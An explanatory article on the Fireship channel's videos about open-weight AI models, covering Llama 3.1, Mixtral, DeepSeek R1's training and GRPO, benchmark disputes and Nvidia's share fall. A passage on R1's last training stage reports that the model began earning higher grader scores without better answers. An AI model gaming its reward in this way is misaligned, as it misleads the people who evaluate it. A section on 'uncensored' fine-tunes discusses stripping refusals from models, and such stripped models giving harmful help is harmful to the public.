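# Fireship's Coverage of Open-Weight AI Models and DeepSeek R1

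## Fireship and its coverage of Llama and Mistral before DeepSeek

Fireship is a YouTube channel about programming, created by the software developer Jeff Delaney. It publishes tutorials and The Code Report, a satirical news series with videos that last a few minutes each. Much of the series is about open-weight AI models, which are language models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It covered Meta's Llama models and compared them with Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. In January 2025, it published three videos about the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and the fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price that followed its release.

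Delaney approaches the subject as an app developer. He describes himself on his GitHub donations page, *Become a sponsor to Jeff Delaney*, as an independent consultant who specialises in tools for web and phone apps. He also has some machine-learning experience. In *Fireship.io*, CodingCat.dev's summary of a podcast interview, he recalls entering public machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle and giving them up for lack of time.

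The channel joined YouTube on 7 April 2017, according to vidIQ's statistics page *Fireship* (2025). Engineer's Codex's *How Fireship became YouTube's favorite programmer* describes its later development. Delaney began with tutorials on just two tools, covered more topics as his audience grew, and added a series of explainers with titles of the form "X in 100 Seconds". On 1 February 2022 he launched The Code Report, promising "breaking news every programmer should know". AI then drove much of the growth. The channel drew 16.9 million views in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and more than 20 million that December.

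A typical edition covers one news item with jokes and memes and briefly tries the new product. Delaney does not show his face. Many editions have a sponsor. LunarCrush, a social-media tracker, has copied video descriptions that include offers from the learning site Brilliant and from sellers of AI coding tools, so the channel earns money from part of the industry it covers. The Llama video discussed below has no sponsor's message.

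In 2024 Delaney took on an investor, Electrify Video Partners, which buys stakes in established YouTube channels. Electrify credits Fireship with 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million lifetime views. It also says it has been "strengthening the team" there, so later scripts may be the work of several people, though the voice has stayed much the same. Under the general terms described in Electrify's *We scale creator businesses*, the company takes a majority stake, the founder remains creative lead, and Electrify's staff sell the sponsorships. Electrify does not state the size of its stake in Fireship.

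### Weights, licences and memory

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the program combines with the input text. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Developers count them in billions, so "8B" means eight billion parameters. A model with more parameters can capture more complex patterns but is not necessarily better.

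Users of a closed model, such as GPT-4, send text to the owner's servers through an app or a paid programming interface (API) and get text back, but they have no access to the model's numerical weights. The owner of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model on their own machine (local inference) or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples.

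"Open source" is a stronger term than "open-weight", but Delaney, like much of the industry, often uses it for models that are only open-weight. In ordinary software, it means that people may study, change and rebuild the program. Rebuilding a model requires its training data and training code as well as its weights. In *Open Source LLMs*, a University of Michigan lecture on Llama 2, Brooks calls the meaning of the phrase for language models "not totally clear". Interconnects, an AI research newsletter, corrected its article *Llama 2* the day after publication to say that the model was not truly open source.

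Whether a person can use published weights depends first on memory. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits. Quantisation means storing each number more coarsely, in fewer bits, which saves memory at some cost in quality. Common "four-bit" formats come out nearer 4.5 bits, because every small block of weights needs a shared scaling number as well. For the three sizes of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, the rule gives these figures in gigabytes:

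| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 | 70 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 | 405 | 228 |

An RTX 4090, the best graphics card that Nvidia then sold to gamers, has 24 GB of memory. The smallest Llama fits on it without quantisation. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, would need ten such cards just to hold its weights at 4.5 bits per parameter, and a long conversation would take up additional memory. Coarser quantisation would not fit it on one card, because 24 GB leaves less than half a bit per parameter.

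Meta had to make the same calculation for a larger model. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that it cut the 405B model from 16 bits to 8 so that it would run on a single server. A standard server at the time had eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in all. The model's weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits and 405 GB at 8, so only the 8-bit version fits.

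### The Llama 3.1 video of 24 July 2024

The Code Report (2024) covered Llama 3.1 the day after its release. *Zuck's new Llama is a beast*, an issue of the newsletter The AI Dispatch, repeats phrases from the video's script and probably takes its heading from the video's title. Delaney opens with a caricature of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wakesurfing in a tuxedo, then calls the new model free and "arguably open source".

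He reports that Meta trained the model for months on 16,000 H100s, likely at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, with enough electricity "to power a small country". The electricity comparison is hyperbole, since 16,000 of these chips at 700 watts each draw about 11 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 9,000 American homes. The dollar figure depends on what one counts. Buying 16,000 chips at around $30,000 each would cost nearly half a billion dollars. Renting them for three months at $2 an hour would cost about $70 million, and the chips could then be used for the next model. The same ambiguity caused much confusion about DeepSeek's training costs six months later.

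Delaney is more careful about the licence than his opening line suggests. He says Llama is open source, "Well, kind of", because developers can make money from it unless their app has 700 million monthly users, in which case they must ask Meta for a licence. IBM's *What is Llama 2?* explains that Meta restricted the first LLaMA to research, then opened Llama 2 to any organisation below the same threshold. The video doesn't mention that Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* counts users as of the model's release date, so a start-up that grows past the limit after July 2024 is exempt. In practice the clause is aimed at Meta's rivals. The licence also binds everyone to Meta's acceptable-use policy, which is another reason "open source" is a poor description.

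The video left out another licence term that mattered to developers. Meta now let them use Llama's outputs to improve other models, which its earlier licences had forbidden. Willison welcomed the change and added that researchers had mostly been ignoring the ban.

Delaney is right that the training data is closed. His list of possible sources, which includes the viewer's blog, Facebook posts from 2006 and "maybe even your whatsapp messages", is a joke about Meta's reputation, and he offers no evidence for it. Meta's technical paper gave only proportions for its 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads): roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Willison called this breakdown "somewhat opaque", and nobody could rebuild the model from it.

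The video's clearest technical mistake is Delaney's claim that viewers can look at the code that trained Llama, only 300 lines of Python plus FairScale, a library for spreading training over several chips. The code that fits this description runs a finished model. In the public repository for Llama 3, Meta calls it "a minimal example of loading Llama 3 models and running inference". Users following Meta's setup guide give the script a folder of downloaded weights and a prompt length, and set the number of processes to match the number of pieces the model is split into. The script uses FairScale to spread a model too big for one chip over several while it answers. A training program would also need to feed in data, measure the model's errors, correct the weights, and recover when some of the 16,000 chips fail. The 300 lines include no code for these tasks. The error makes Llama look more open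 than it was, because it credits Meta with releasing training code, one of the things that separate open source from open weights.

Delaney also contrasts Llama's "relatively simple decoder-only transformer" with the mixture-of-experts design of Mixtral, which he calls its biggest open source rival. The designs do differ, but his labels are slightly off because Mixtral is also a decoder-only transformer. Both models generate text one token at a time, based on the preceding tokens, but they differ in how much of the network processes each token. Llama 3.1 is dense, so it uses all its parameters every time. Mixtral 8x7B contains eight sets of "expert" layers, and a small routing component picks two of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, since all eight sets must stay loaded.

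Willison's *Mixtral of experts* describes how Mistral released the model in December 2023. Mistral first posted only a link to an 87 GB download. Three days later it published an explanation, claiming better results than Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks and six times faster inference. Mistral used the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence with no cap on users, which made Mixtral legally more open than Llama 2. Like Meta, however, Mistral did not release its training data.

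Delaney says the open weights matter most to developers, who no longer have to pay for GPT-4's API. He jokes that they can host the model themselves and "pay a cloud provider a bunch of money" for rented chips instead. The joke is fair to the 405B model, which needs a server that few people own, but it leaves out that developers also gain a choice of hosts and the freedom to alter the model. Delaney tried to run the model locally and downloaded 230 GB of weights with Ollama, a program for running models at home, but his RTX 4090 could not run them, as the memory rule predicts. He sends viewers to free hosted versions instead, and in The Code Report he names Meta.ai, the chip company Groq and Nvidia's playground.

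Delaney thinks "benchmarks lie", so he tries the model himself. His favourite test is to ask for a web application in Svelte 5, a then unreleased version of a web framework, using a new feature called runes. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ever got it right first time. Llama 405B failed "pretty miserably" and seemed to have no information about the feature. The test is weak evidence of programming skill because it uses a single prompt and favours models trained on recent documentation. But it resembles what a working programmer wants from an assistant, and his overall verdict, that Llama is decent at code but clearly behind Claude, rests on more than that one trial. He also passes on early reactions from "random weirdos on the internet", who found the big Llama disappointing and the small ones impressive. Willison thought better of the big model, which he placed level with GPT-4o and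 Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks, but he was just as pleased with the small ones.

Delaney ends the video by calling Meta "the only big tech company keeping it real" in AI, though he says the praise feels wrong to give and is sure that there is "an evil ulterior motive hidden in there somewhere". He was praising a release policy that Meta could change at any time. A list of Fireship uploads shows that by 2025 the channel had a video called *Zuckerberg is Looking Pretty Desperate Right Now*, about Meta's expensive efforts to catch up. The weights of Llama 3.1 stayed in circulation regardless. In February 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Taalas, a Canadian start-up, had built the 8B version directly into a chip, with its parameters compressed to a mix of 3 and 6 bits, and was serving 17,000 tokens a second.

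### Were the models plateauing?

Near the end of the video, Delaney turns from Llama to AI progress in general. He says several companies have now trained massive models on massive computers, and "they're all plateauing at the same level of capability". In his account, OpenAI made a huge leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but there have been only "small incremental gains" since. He compares AI to aviation, which went from propellers to jets but never got to lightspeed engines. He adds that superintelligence is "nowhere in sight" and that AI "still hasn't even replaced programmers".

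In July 2024, it was reasonable to conclude that the leading companies were at about the same level, and Willison's comparison supports this. But it does not follow that they had reached a ceiling, because companies that use similar methods and similar amounts of computing power will get similar results whether or not further progress is possible.

The hardware requirements for a given level of ability were also falling quickly, which top scores alone did not show. In *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, Willison (2024) found that December that Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, matched the GPT-4 class on a 64 GB MacBook he had bought in January 2023. Twenty months earlier, the same machine could run only something closer to GPT-3.

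Models broke through this ceiling within weeks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Until then companies had improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. For its reasoning models, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward, and let the model use more computing power on each question. These methods would still have been available if larger training runs had stopped producing improvements. By early 2025 Fireship was comparing reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7.

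The line about programmers has held up worst. In Fireship's *7 new open source AI tools you need right now…* (2026), dated 12 March, the narrator rules out any return to "the good old days of hand crafted code" and offers tools for controlling AI agents. He is as sarcastic as ever, joking about enslaving the machines, but his point is serious. The leading models of 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programmers still have work to do, so the literal claim of 2024 remains partly true, but the forecast it supported, that gains would be small from then on, was wrong.

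### The welcome for "uncensored" versions

Delaney thinks the real power of Llama lies in fine-tuning, and he looks forward to "some amazing uncensored fine-tuned models like Dolphin". Dolphin is a series of models by the developer Eric Hartford. AI News' *Dolphin Mixtral 8x7b is wild* (2023) describes them as released models with further training that makes them less likely to refuse requests. It expresses some surprise at their popularity, since Mistral's models were already known for refusing few requests.

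JetBrains' *Running Uncensored and Open Source LLMs on Your Local Machine*, the announcement of a talk about Ollama, argues for such models because vendors, to avoid blame for awkward answers, add limits that often stop a model from answering reasonable questions. A novelist with a violent plot or a nurse asking about overdoses might run into these limits. The announcement also cites privacy, because everything runs on the user's own hardware. That is a good argument for local inference but not for uncensored models in particular, since an unmodified Llama 8B on a laptop is just as private.

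The objection is that models are right to refuse some requests. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder* raised this objection to Mistral's first model in 2023. Mistral stated only after the release that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Supporters of rapid AI development cheered, and Mistral held that an open approach to the technology is necessary. A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, ban accounts and quickly repair weak safeguards. A company that releases its weights can't do any of this for copies people have already downloaded.

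Defenders of open models answer that the danger is easy to overstate. When an op-ed called these models "uniquely dangerous" and urged regulation, Willison dismissed it as "very poorly considered" in *Open Source LLMs with Simon Willison*. One sound argument for the defenders' view is that a description of a crime adds little to what a library or search engine already offers, so the danger should be judged by how much more a model helps than other sources do.

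How much extra help that is depends on what the model can do, and on this point the two halves of Delaney's commentary are in tension. If models really had levelled off in July 2024, when the largest open one could not write a small Svelte app, a version without safeguards would have been a modest risk and his welcome would have been easy to defend. But models kept improving, including the open ones. In September 2026 Willison (2026) reported on Muse Glimmer, a 30B open-weight model that Meta had optimised to carry out whole tasks by itself. At 4.5 bits it takes up about 17 GB, so it fits on the graphics card that Delaney found inadequate. An agent that can write code, run it, read the error and try again has many of the abilities needed to break into a computer system, or to find the vulnerability before an intruder does. Defenders can often get the same help from a closed service, but intruders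 have more reason to want a model that never refuses and that no company is monitoring.

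## The 21 January 2025 video: how R1 works and how to run it

Six months after telling viewers that AI models had levelled off, Delaney reported on a clear advance. *This free Chinese AI just crushed OpenAI's $200 o1 model* (The Code Report, 2025), published on 21 January, covers R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the day before. Delaney says that it "rivals OpenAI's o1", for which he is "stupidly paying $200 a month".

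The price comparison slightly overstates R1's advantage. OpenAI's $200 plan included o1 pro, a stronger mode of o1, while its $20 plan included limited use of ordinary o1. DeepSeek compared R1 only with ordinary o1. But R1 was still much cheaper for developers who pay by the token. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, a review from the same week, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives prices of $60 per million output tokens for o1 and about $2.19 for R1, a factor of 27.

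Delaney divides the tech world into pessimists, who think AI is overhyped and "plateaued with GPT-3.5", and optimists, who expect superintelligence and Ray Kurzweil's technological singularity. He says nobody knows who is right, but "pessimists sound smart, while optimists make money". He thinks optimism is hard because it means trusting "hype jedis like Sam Altman", OpenAI's chief executive, and "closed AI companies like OpenAI". He jokes that R1 is China's gift to the world in return for the lifting of the TikTok ban.

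R1 removes some of the need for trust because users can keep the weights and read the model's whole chain of thought, which OpenAI hid in o1. They still have to trust DeepSeek's account of how it trained the model.

Delaney is right that R1's MIT licence allows commercial use, and unlike Llama's licence it sets no limit on the number of users. DeepSeek also invited developers to train other models on R1's outputs. However, Willison noticed that DeepSeek had put the MIT licence on two smaller models that came with R1 and were built from Llama, and he doubted that Meta's terms allowed it.

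### Did R1 skip supervised fine-tuning?

The video's main technical claim is that DeepSeek "doesn't use any supervised fine-tuning" and relies on "direct reinforcement learning" instead. This is true of R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek released alongside R1, but not of R1 itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came out with the models in January, and its abstract already distinguished the two. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September. The mistake was easy to make, and Mowshowitz, who went through the paper in detail, also wrote that DeepSeek had done no supervised fine-tuning as a preliminary step.

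Delaney also slightly muddles supervised fine-tuning. He says developers show a model worked examples and "then evaluate the answers with another model or a human", but that evaluation belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate technique. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the text of the examples, without anyone grading its answers.

To make R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They gave it questions with checkable answers and told it to write out its reasoning before answering, but didn't show it how to reason. The model received one reward for correct answers, which a program checked against an answer key or by running the model's code on test cases, and another for using the right layout. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024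 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and late in training it began to write "wait" much more often as it went back over its work.

Delaney's image of a model that pulls itself up "by its own bootstraps" suits R1-Zero fairly well, but the starting model mattered. V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. When the researchers tried the same method on two early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. They also tested whether the method needed a model that had seen the outputs of earlier reasoning models. They used Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version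 that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. The method therefore worked without those outputs, at least for a base model that was already good at mathematics.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, however. It mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of thought, and it was poor at writing and at general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Starting examples.** R1-Zero answered thousands of questions, and the researchers kept the correct, readable answers. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, with human checks. The researchers then fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
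2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on checkable problems, as R1-Zero had, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Fine-tuning on 804,745 samples.** About 600,000 were correct reasoning answers that the researchers had collected from the stage 2 model. The rest covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.
4. **More reinforcement learning.** Checkable problems continued to earn rule-based rewards. For the last 400 of 1,700 steps, the researchers added general requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

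Sources disagree about which model was fine-tuned in stage 3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later updated to include R1, says it was the stage 2 model. *DeepSeek-R1* lists V3-Base as the starting point in its training settings. If so, the final model's weights did not come directly from the first round of reinforcement learning. R1 would have learned the results of that round by imitating text, so its training would differ even more from the video's description.

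The scores after each stage show why DeepSeek used both methods. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and in AlpacaEval, another model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
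| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The starting examples made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, and the later stages restored its mathematical ability. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on some tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%). The researchers call both training on examples and reinforcement learning "indispensable". Reinforcement learning let the model find ways of reasoning that people had not written down, but it needs a reliable reward, and tasks such as writing a poem have no answer key to base one on.

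### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Delaney says it looks complicated but comes down to this: the model tries each problem several times, the answers go into a group and get reward scores, and the model "learns to adjust its approach for answers with a higher score". That is a good summary for two sentences, but it leaves out how the algorithm uses the group. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group to get a number called the advantage:

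advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Training therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

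Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when the rewards in a group hardly vary, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses as a bias. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If only one is right, it gets an advantage of about +3.87, but if half are right, each right answer gets only +1. A rare success therefore has a much stronger effect on the model.

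Delaney also leaves out the limits on each update. For each answer, training tries to increase this quantity:

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL

The ratio is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function holds the ratio within a range, so the model gains nothing by raising the probability of a good answer beyond the upper limit in one update. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Guo and colleagues set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over a long training run. Some later developers have gone further. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools for mathematics, drops the penalty altogether.

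GRPO's main attraction is that it needs fewer computing resources than the usual method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model of about the same size to predict, from a partial answer, how much reward the finished one will earn. That takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is especially hard for a reasoning model, which may discard its earlier work partway through an answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

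Delaney's biggest omission is where the reward comes from. He says R1 learns by "eventually finding the right solution, just like a real human". The model isn't given the solution, but the training program must have the answer or a way to test for it. That is why the method worked so well for mathematics and programming contests. For general requests, DeepSeek had to use other models to score the answers, and the company kept that phase short because R1 began to earn higher scores without giving better answers.

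### The model Delaney ran

Delaney downloaded a 7B version of R1 through Ollama. He says it "weighs about 4.7 gigabytes", while the full 671B model is over 400 GB and needs "some pretty heavy duty hardware". He recommends the 32B version for performance on a par with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. Ollama lists the 7B version at 4.7 GB, the 32B at 20 GB and the full model at 404 GB, all quantised to about four or five bits per parameter. The 32B file would just fit on Delaney's 24 GB graphics card, leaving little memory for a long chain of thought.

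Only the 671B model is R1, although a viewer could easily take the three for sizes of one model. The download that Ollama labels "deepseek-r1:7b" is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model to reproduce the roughly 800,000 samples from R1's third stage. They did not use reinforcement learning on it, although they expected that doing so would have improved it. Delaney said that R1 does without supervised fine-tuning, but DeepSeek had trained the model on his machine by supervised fine-tuning alone.

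For small models, imitation worked better. The researchers trained a 32B Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. Their distilled 32B model scored 72.6%.

DeepSeek published these results for the models in the video, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a model that does not reason at length:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
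|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| o1 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 | 2061 |
| Distilled 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| Distilled 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use problems from programming contests. Delaney's advice about the 32B version holds up, since that version beat o1-mini on everything except the Codeforces rating. The 7B version is remarkable for a file smaller than many video games, but it is far weaker than R1, especially in programming. The gap on MATH-500 is narrow. On LiveCodeBench the 7B version scored only slightly better than GPT-4o, though its Codeforces rating was far higher. In the video Delaney tries it on a mathematics problem, the kind of task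 it does best. A viewer who did the same, or a programmer who tried it on code and was disappointed, would have learned little about R1, because they were testing how well a quantised Qwen model could imitate it.

The video's practical advice applies to the whole family. Delaney tells viewers to keep prompts "as concise and direct as possible", because the model does its own thinking. Guo and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, so they recommend describing only the problem and the desired output format. Delaney says that reasoning models are for hard problems, such as advanced mathematics, puzzles and code that needs planning. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning for each, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. The extra reasoning is worthwhile for a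 contest problem but wastes time on a simple question, which R1 sometimes overthinks.

The visible reasoning, which Delaney calls "pretty cool", can make the model seem more human than it is. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose the chattier "I" for R1 because users liked it, but warned that this style might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

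### Benchmarks, vibes and FrontierMath

Delaney reports that R1 is on a par with o1 and ahead of it in some mathematics and software engineering tests, then tells viewers to "never trust benchmarks". His report is accurate, but the leads are very small. R1's lead on AIME is 0.6 percentage points, less than a fifth of one question on a 30-question test. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 scored 48.9%. On Aider, another programming test, o1 was clearly ahead, with 61.7% to R1's 53.3%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from China.

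People usually distrust test scores because a model may have seen the questions in training. Guo and colleagues removed texts that shared exact phrases with the tests, but they admit that paraphrases could have got through. The AIME of February 2025 is a better check because it was held after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so R1's ability was real, though o1 was slightly ahead.

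Delaney gives a different reason. Epoch AI, the research group behind the popular mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, had "only recently disclosed that they've been funded by OpenAI", which he says "feels a bit like a conflict of interest". FrontierMath is a set of very hard unpublished problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on it, when the previous best was 2%.

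The facts support his complaint. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it gets only the questions. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the statement, so it could not yet have used it to check o3's score. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, and received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It was free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many did not know, and Epoch AI says it should have been more systematic and transparent.

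In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not verify that promise. Even if OpenAI kept it, having the solutions would let the company measure its progress on the test, which its competitors could not do. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the arrangement gave people good reason to want an independent check. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI also had to address errors in 42% of the problems.

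None of this affects R1's scores, because DeepSeek did not report a FrontierMath result. If the arrangement helped anyone, it helped OpenAI.

Delaney prefers to "just go off of vibes", meaning his own impression from using a model, as with the Svelte test he gave Llama. A private question is unlikely to be in the training data, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Mowshowitz describes a game-theory puzzle that one user said R1 had solved and o1 pro had failed three times. When Mowshowitz gave R1 the same puzzle, it answered incorrectly and repeated the mistake after he pointed it out. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, reduces the effect of this variation by collecting many votes. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for length and style.

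Mowshowitz judged R1 "still a notch below o1" in quality and further behind o1 pro. That is less favorable than Delaney's "on par" and much less favorable than the "crushed" in the video's title. He had also seen several people report that o1 had more world knowledge, though he had not encountered this himself. DeepSeek's figures support those reports, with o1 scoring 47.0% and R1 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Mowshowitz still thought R1 was a serious reasoning model at a very low price, and he liked reading its chain of thought, which he often found more useful than the answer.

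## The 27 January 2025 video: Nvidia's fall and the closed labs' moats

Delaney returned to R1 six days later with *Big Tech in panic mode... Did DeepSeek R1 just pop the AI bubble?*, released on 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares crashed. Transcripts appear in GoTranscript's *DeepSeek R1 Disrupts Big Tech and Shocks Wall Street* (2025) and on VoiceTube (2025). Delaney first predicts that Nvidia's stock "is in for a bloodbath today" and later says the panic has "just wiped out nearly a trillion dollars in value", so he probably finished the script while the market was falling.

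Delaney was right about the scale. Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost roughly $600 billion in value (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*), which implies it had been worth about $3.5 trillion. TechSpot calls the one-day loss a record. Delaney names Nvidia as the biggest loser, which is true in dollars, but some companies lost a larger percentage of their value. By mid-afternoon the chipmaker Broadcom was down more than 19%, and Vistra, a power company whose shares had soared on hopes of selling electricity to data centres, was down more than 25%.

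The timing is odd because DeepSeek had already released R1 on 20 January and published its training costs in December. Over the following week, R1 reached a wider audience. Delaney says that "normies have been learning about R1", and DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. Specialists were surprised too. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, had covered R1 the week before and admitted that he had "totally failed to anticipate" the wider reaction.

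Without its jokes, the video's argument goes like this:

1. R1 beats the best closed models.
2. It cost less than $10 million.
3. It runs on "relatively cheap consumer hardware".
4. It is free.
5. So DeepSeek has "walked right over OpenAI's moat", the lasting advantage that was supposed to keep competitors from taking its customers.
6. Investors therefore can't earn back the billions they have put into AI, and Nvidia, which depends on their spending, is in trouble.

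Delaney states the conclusion as a frightened investor's question: "how are we going to make any mother-effin' money?" In his sign-off, he jokingly declares the AI hype over and looks forward to "artificial meat printers". He also jokes that R1 wins at mathematics even though OpenAI "had the answers in advance", a reference to FrontierMath.

The claim about quality is a little too strong. R1 was roughly level with o1, and OpenAI had already announced the more capable o3. Delaney adds that R1 beats Google's Gemini, but *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) points out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. It cost less to use than R1 and scored higher on the three benchmarks Google reported.

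### What DeepSeek spent

The "less than $10 million" figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives the cost of V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. The company multiplied the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for sale in China, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek did not publish the equivalent figures for R1 until September 2025, with the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

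| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero (512 chips for about 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
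| R1: training (512 chips for about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

Delaney's figure is therefore correct for the computing time in the final training runs, although nearly all of that money went into V3. In September, the reverse mistake of leaving out V3's cost became common. CTV News compared the $294,000 for R1 with the much higher figures for American models, even though R1 could not exist without V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* includes the roughly $6 million for the base model.

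Many people doubted that the number of GPU-hours could be so low. The figure can be checked because the size of the model and the amount of text determine how much arithmetic a training run takes. Stratechery puts V3's training at 333.3 billion operations per token and the top speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips at 3.97 billion billion operations a second. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 14 days. DeepSeek reported the equivalent of 54 days, so its chips ran at about a quarter of their rated speed, which is believable for chips that spend much of their time waiting for data. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula for training costs and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure.

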